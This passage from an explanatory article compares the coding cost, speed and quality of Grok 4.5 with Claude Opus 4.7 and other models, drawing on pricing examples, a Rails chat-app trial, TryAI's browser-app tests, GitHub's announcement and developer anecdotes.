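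If the same tokens were sent in 25 much longer requests, as might happen late in a session on a large project, each request would contain about 248,000 tokens. At that length, all of Grok 4.5's prices double, which would raise its total to $7.40. Opus 4.7 would then cost $2.15 less, if its prices don't change with length. Osmani warned that work on large codebases often falls into this higher price tier.

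SpaceXAI has since lowered its list price for cached input to $0.30, which would reduce the cost of the 60-round task to $2.50, less than half of Opus 4.7's.

These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens, to isolate the effect of prices, and leave out any charge for storing text in the cache. In practice, Grok 4.5 usually uses fewer tokens, so it would often be cheaper even at the higher rates. Many programmers pay for a monthly subscription instead of by the token, so the cost of a single task may not matter to them until they reach the plan's limit.

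### Hands-on trials

Among the trials published by programmers and companies, only AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) included Opus 4.7. It gave each model the same instructions to build a ChatGPT-style chat application, with tests, in the web framework Rails. The blogger reviewed the code manually and scored it out of 100, and a second judge scored it without knowing which model had written it.

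| Model | Score | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 97 | 18 minutes | $7.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95 | 17 minutes | $6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 16 minutes | $5.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 18 minutes | $10.00 |

Grok 4.5 was two minutes faster than Opus 4.7 and 27% cheaper. Each model had only one run, so the two-minute difference could easily be chance, but it fits the near-tie in Artificial Analysis's much larger test. The blogger's earlier estimate of $1.10 for Opus 4.7 didn't include the 5 to 15 million cached tokens that a run typically reads.

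Grok 4.5 lost points because its application sent each new message to the chatbot twice, once in the conversation history and once separately. Its own tests passed because they used a history that didn't include the new message.

The ten-point gap in quality is weak evidence against Grok 4.5. It comes from one application per model, and the scores depend heavily on how closely the blogger inspects each one. The blogger cut GPT-5.5's score from 96 to 85 after a second inspection, partly because of a configuration file that earlier reviews had examined too lightly. The post mentions no second inspection of Opus 4.7.

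TryAI's *We made Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, and Claude build the same apps* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but not Opus 4.7. Each model had one attempt at three small browser programs, plus a retry if nothing appeared on screen. On the first attempt, both Claude models produced a Rubik's cube that scrambles and solves itself. Grok 4.5 first produced a title and buttons but no cube, then succeeded on its retry. GPT-5.5 drew a single dark face. All four models produced a working particle simulation and a playable brick-breaking game, and TryAI preferred GPT-5.5's simulation for its looks.

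TryAI also measured speed and cost, and Grok 4.5 was the fastest and cheapest of the models it tested. But Rocky quotes costs of 0.002 cents per reply for Grok 4.5 and 0.004 cents for Opus 4.8, which can't be right, because 0.002 cents buys about three output tokens at Grok 4.5's list price. The figures are probably in dollars and refer to short replies, since a whole program would cost more.

When GitHub announced that its customers could use Grok 4.5, it reported "strong results" from internal tests of the model in its coding assistant, Copilot. It said the model was especially good at running several tools at once, and recommended it for urgent work. GitHub published no scores or times and named no other model, so the announcement doesn't show whether Grok 4.5 is faster than Opus 4.7.

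Individual developers mostly praised Grok 4.5's speed and price. Handy AI quotes one who gave it a difficult rewrite that Opus had been struggling with and found that it "aced it, rather quickly and cheaply". Another put it at the lower end of Opus's tier. Osmani reports that the software author Gene Kim got noticeably better results on an advanced engineering task but also some invented Python errors. None of these accounts specifies the version of Opus, and people who write about a new model in its first week are not a representative sample of its users.
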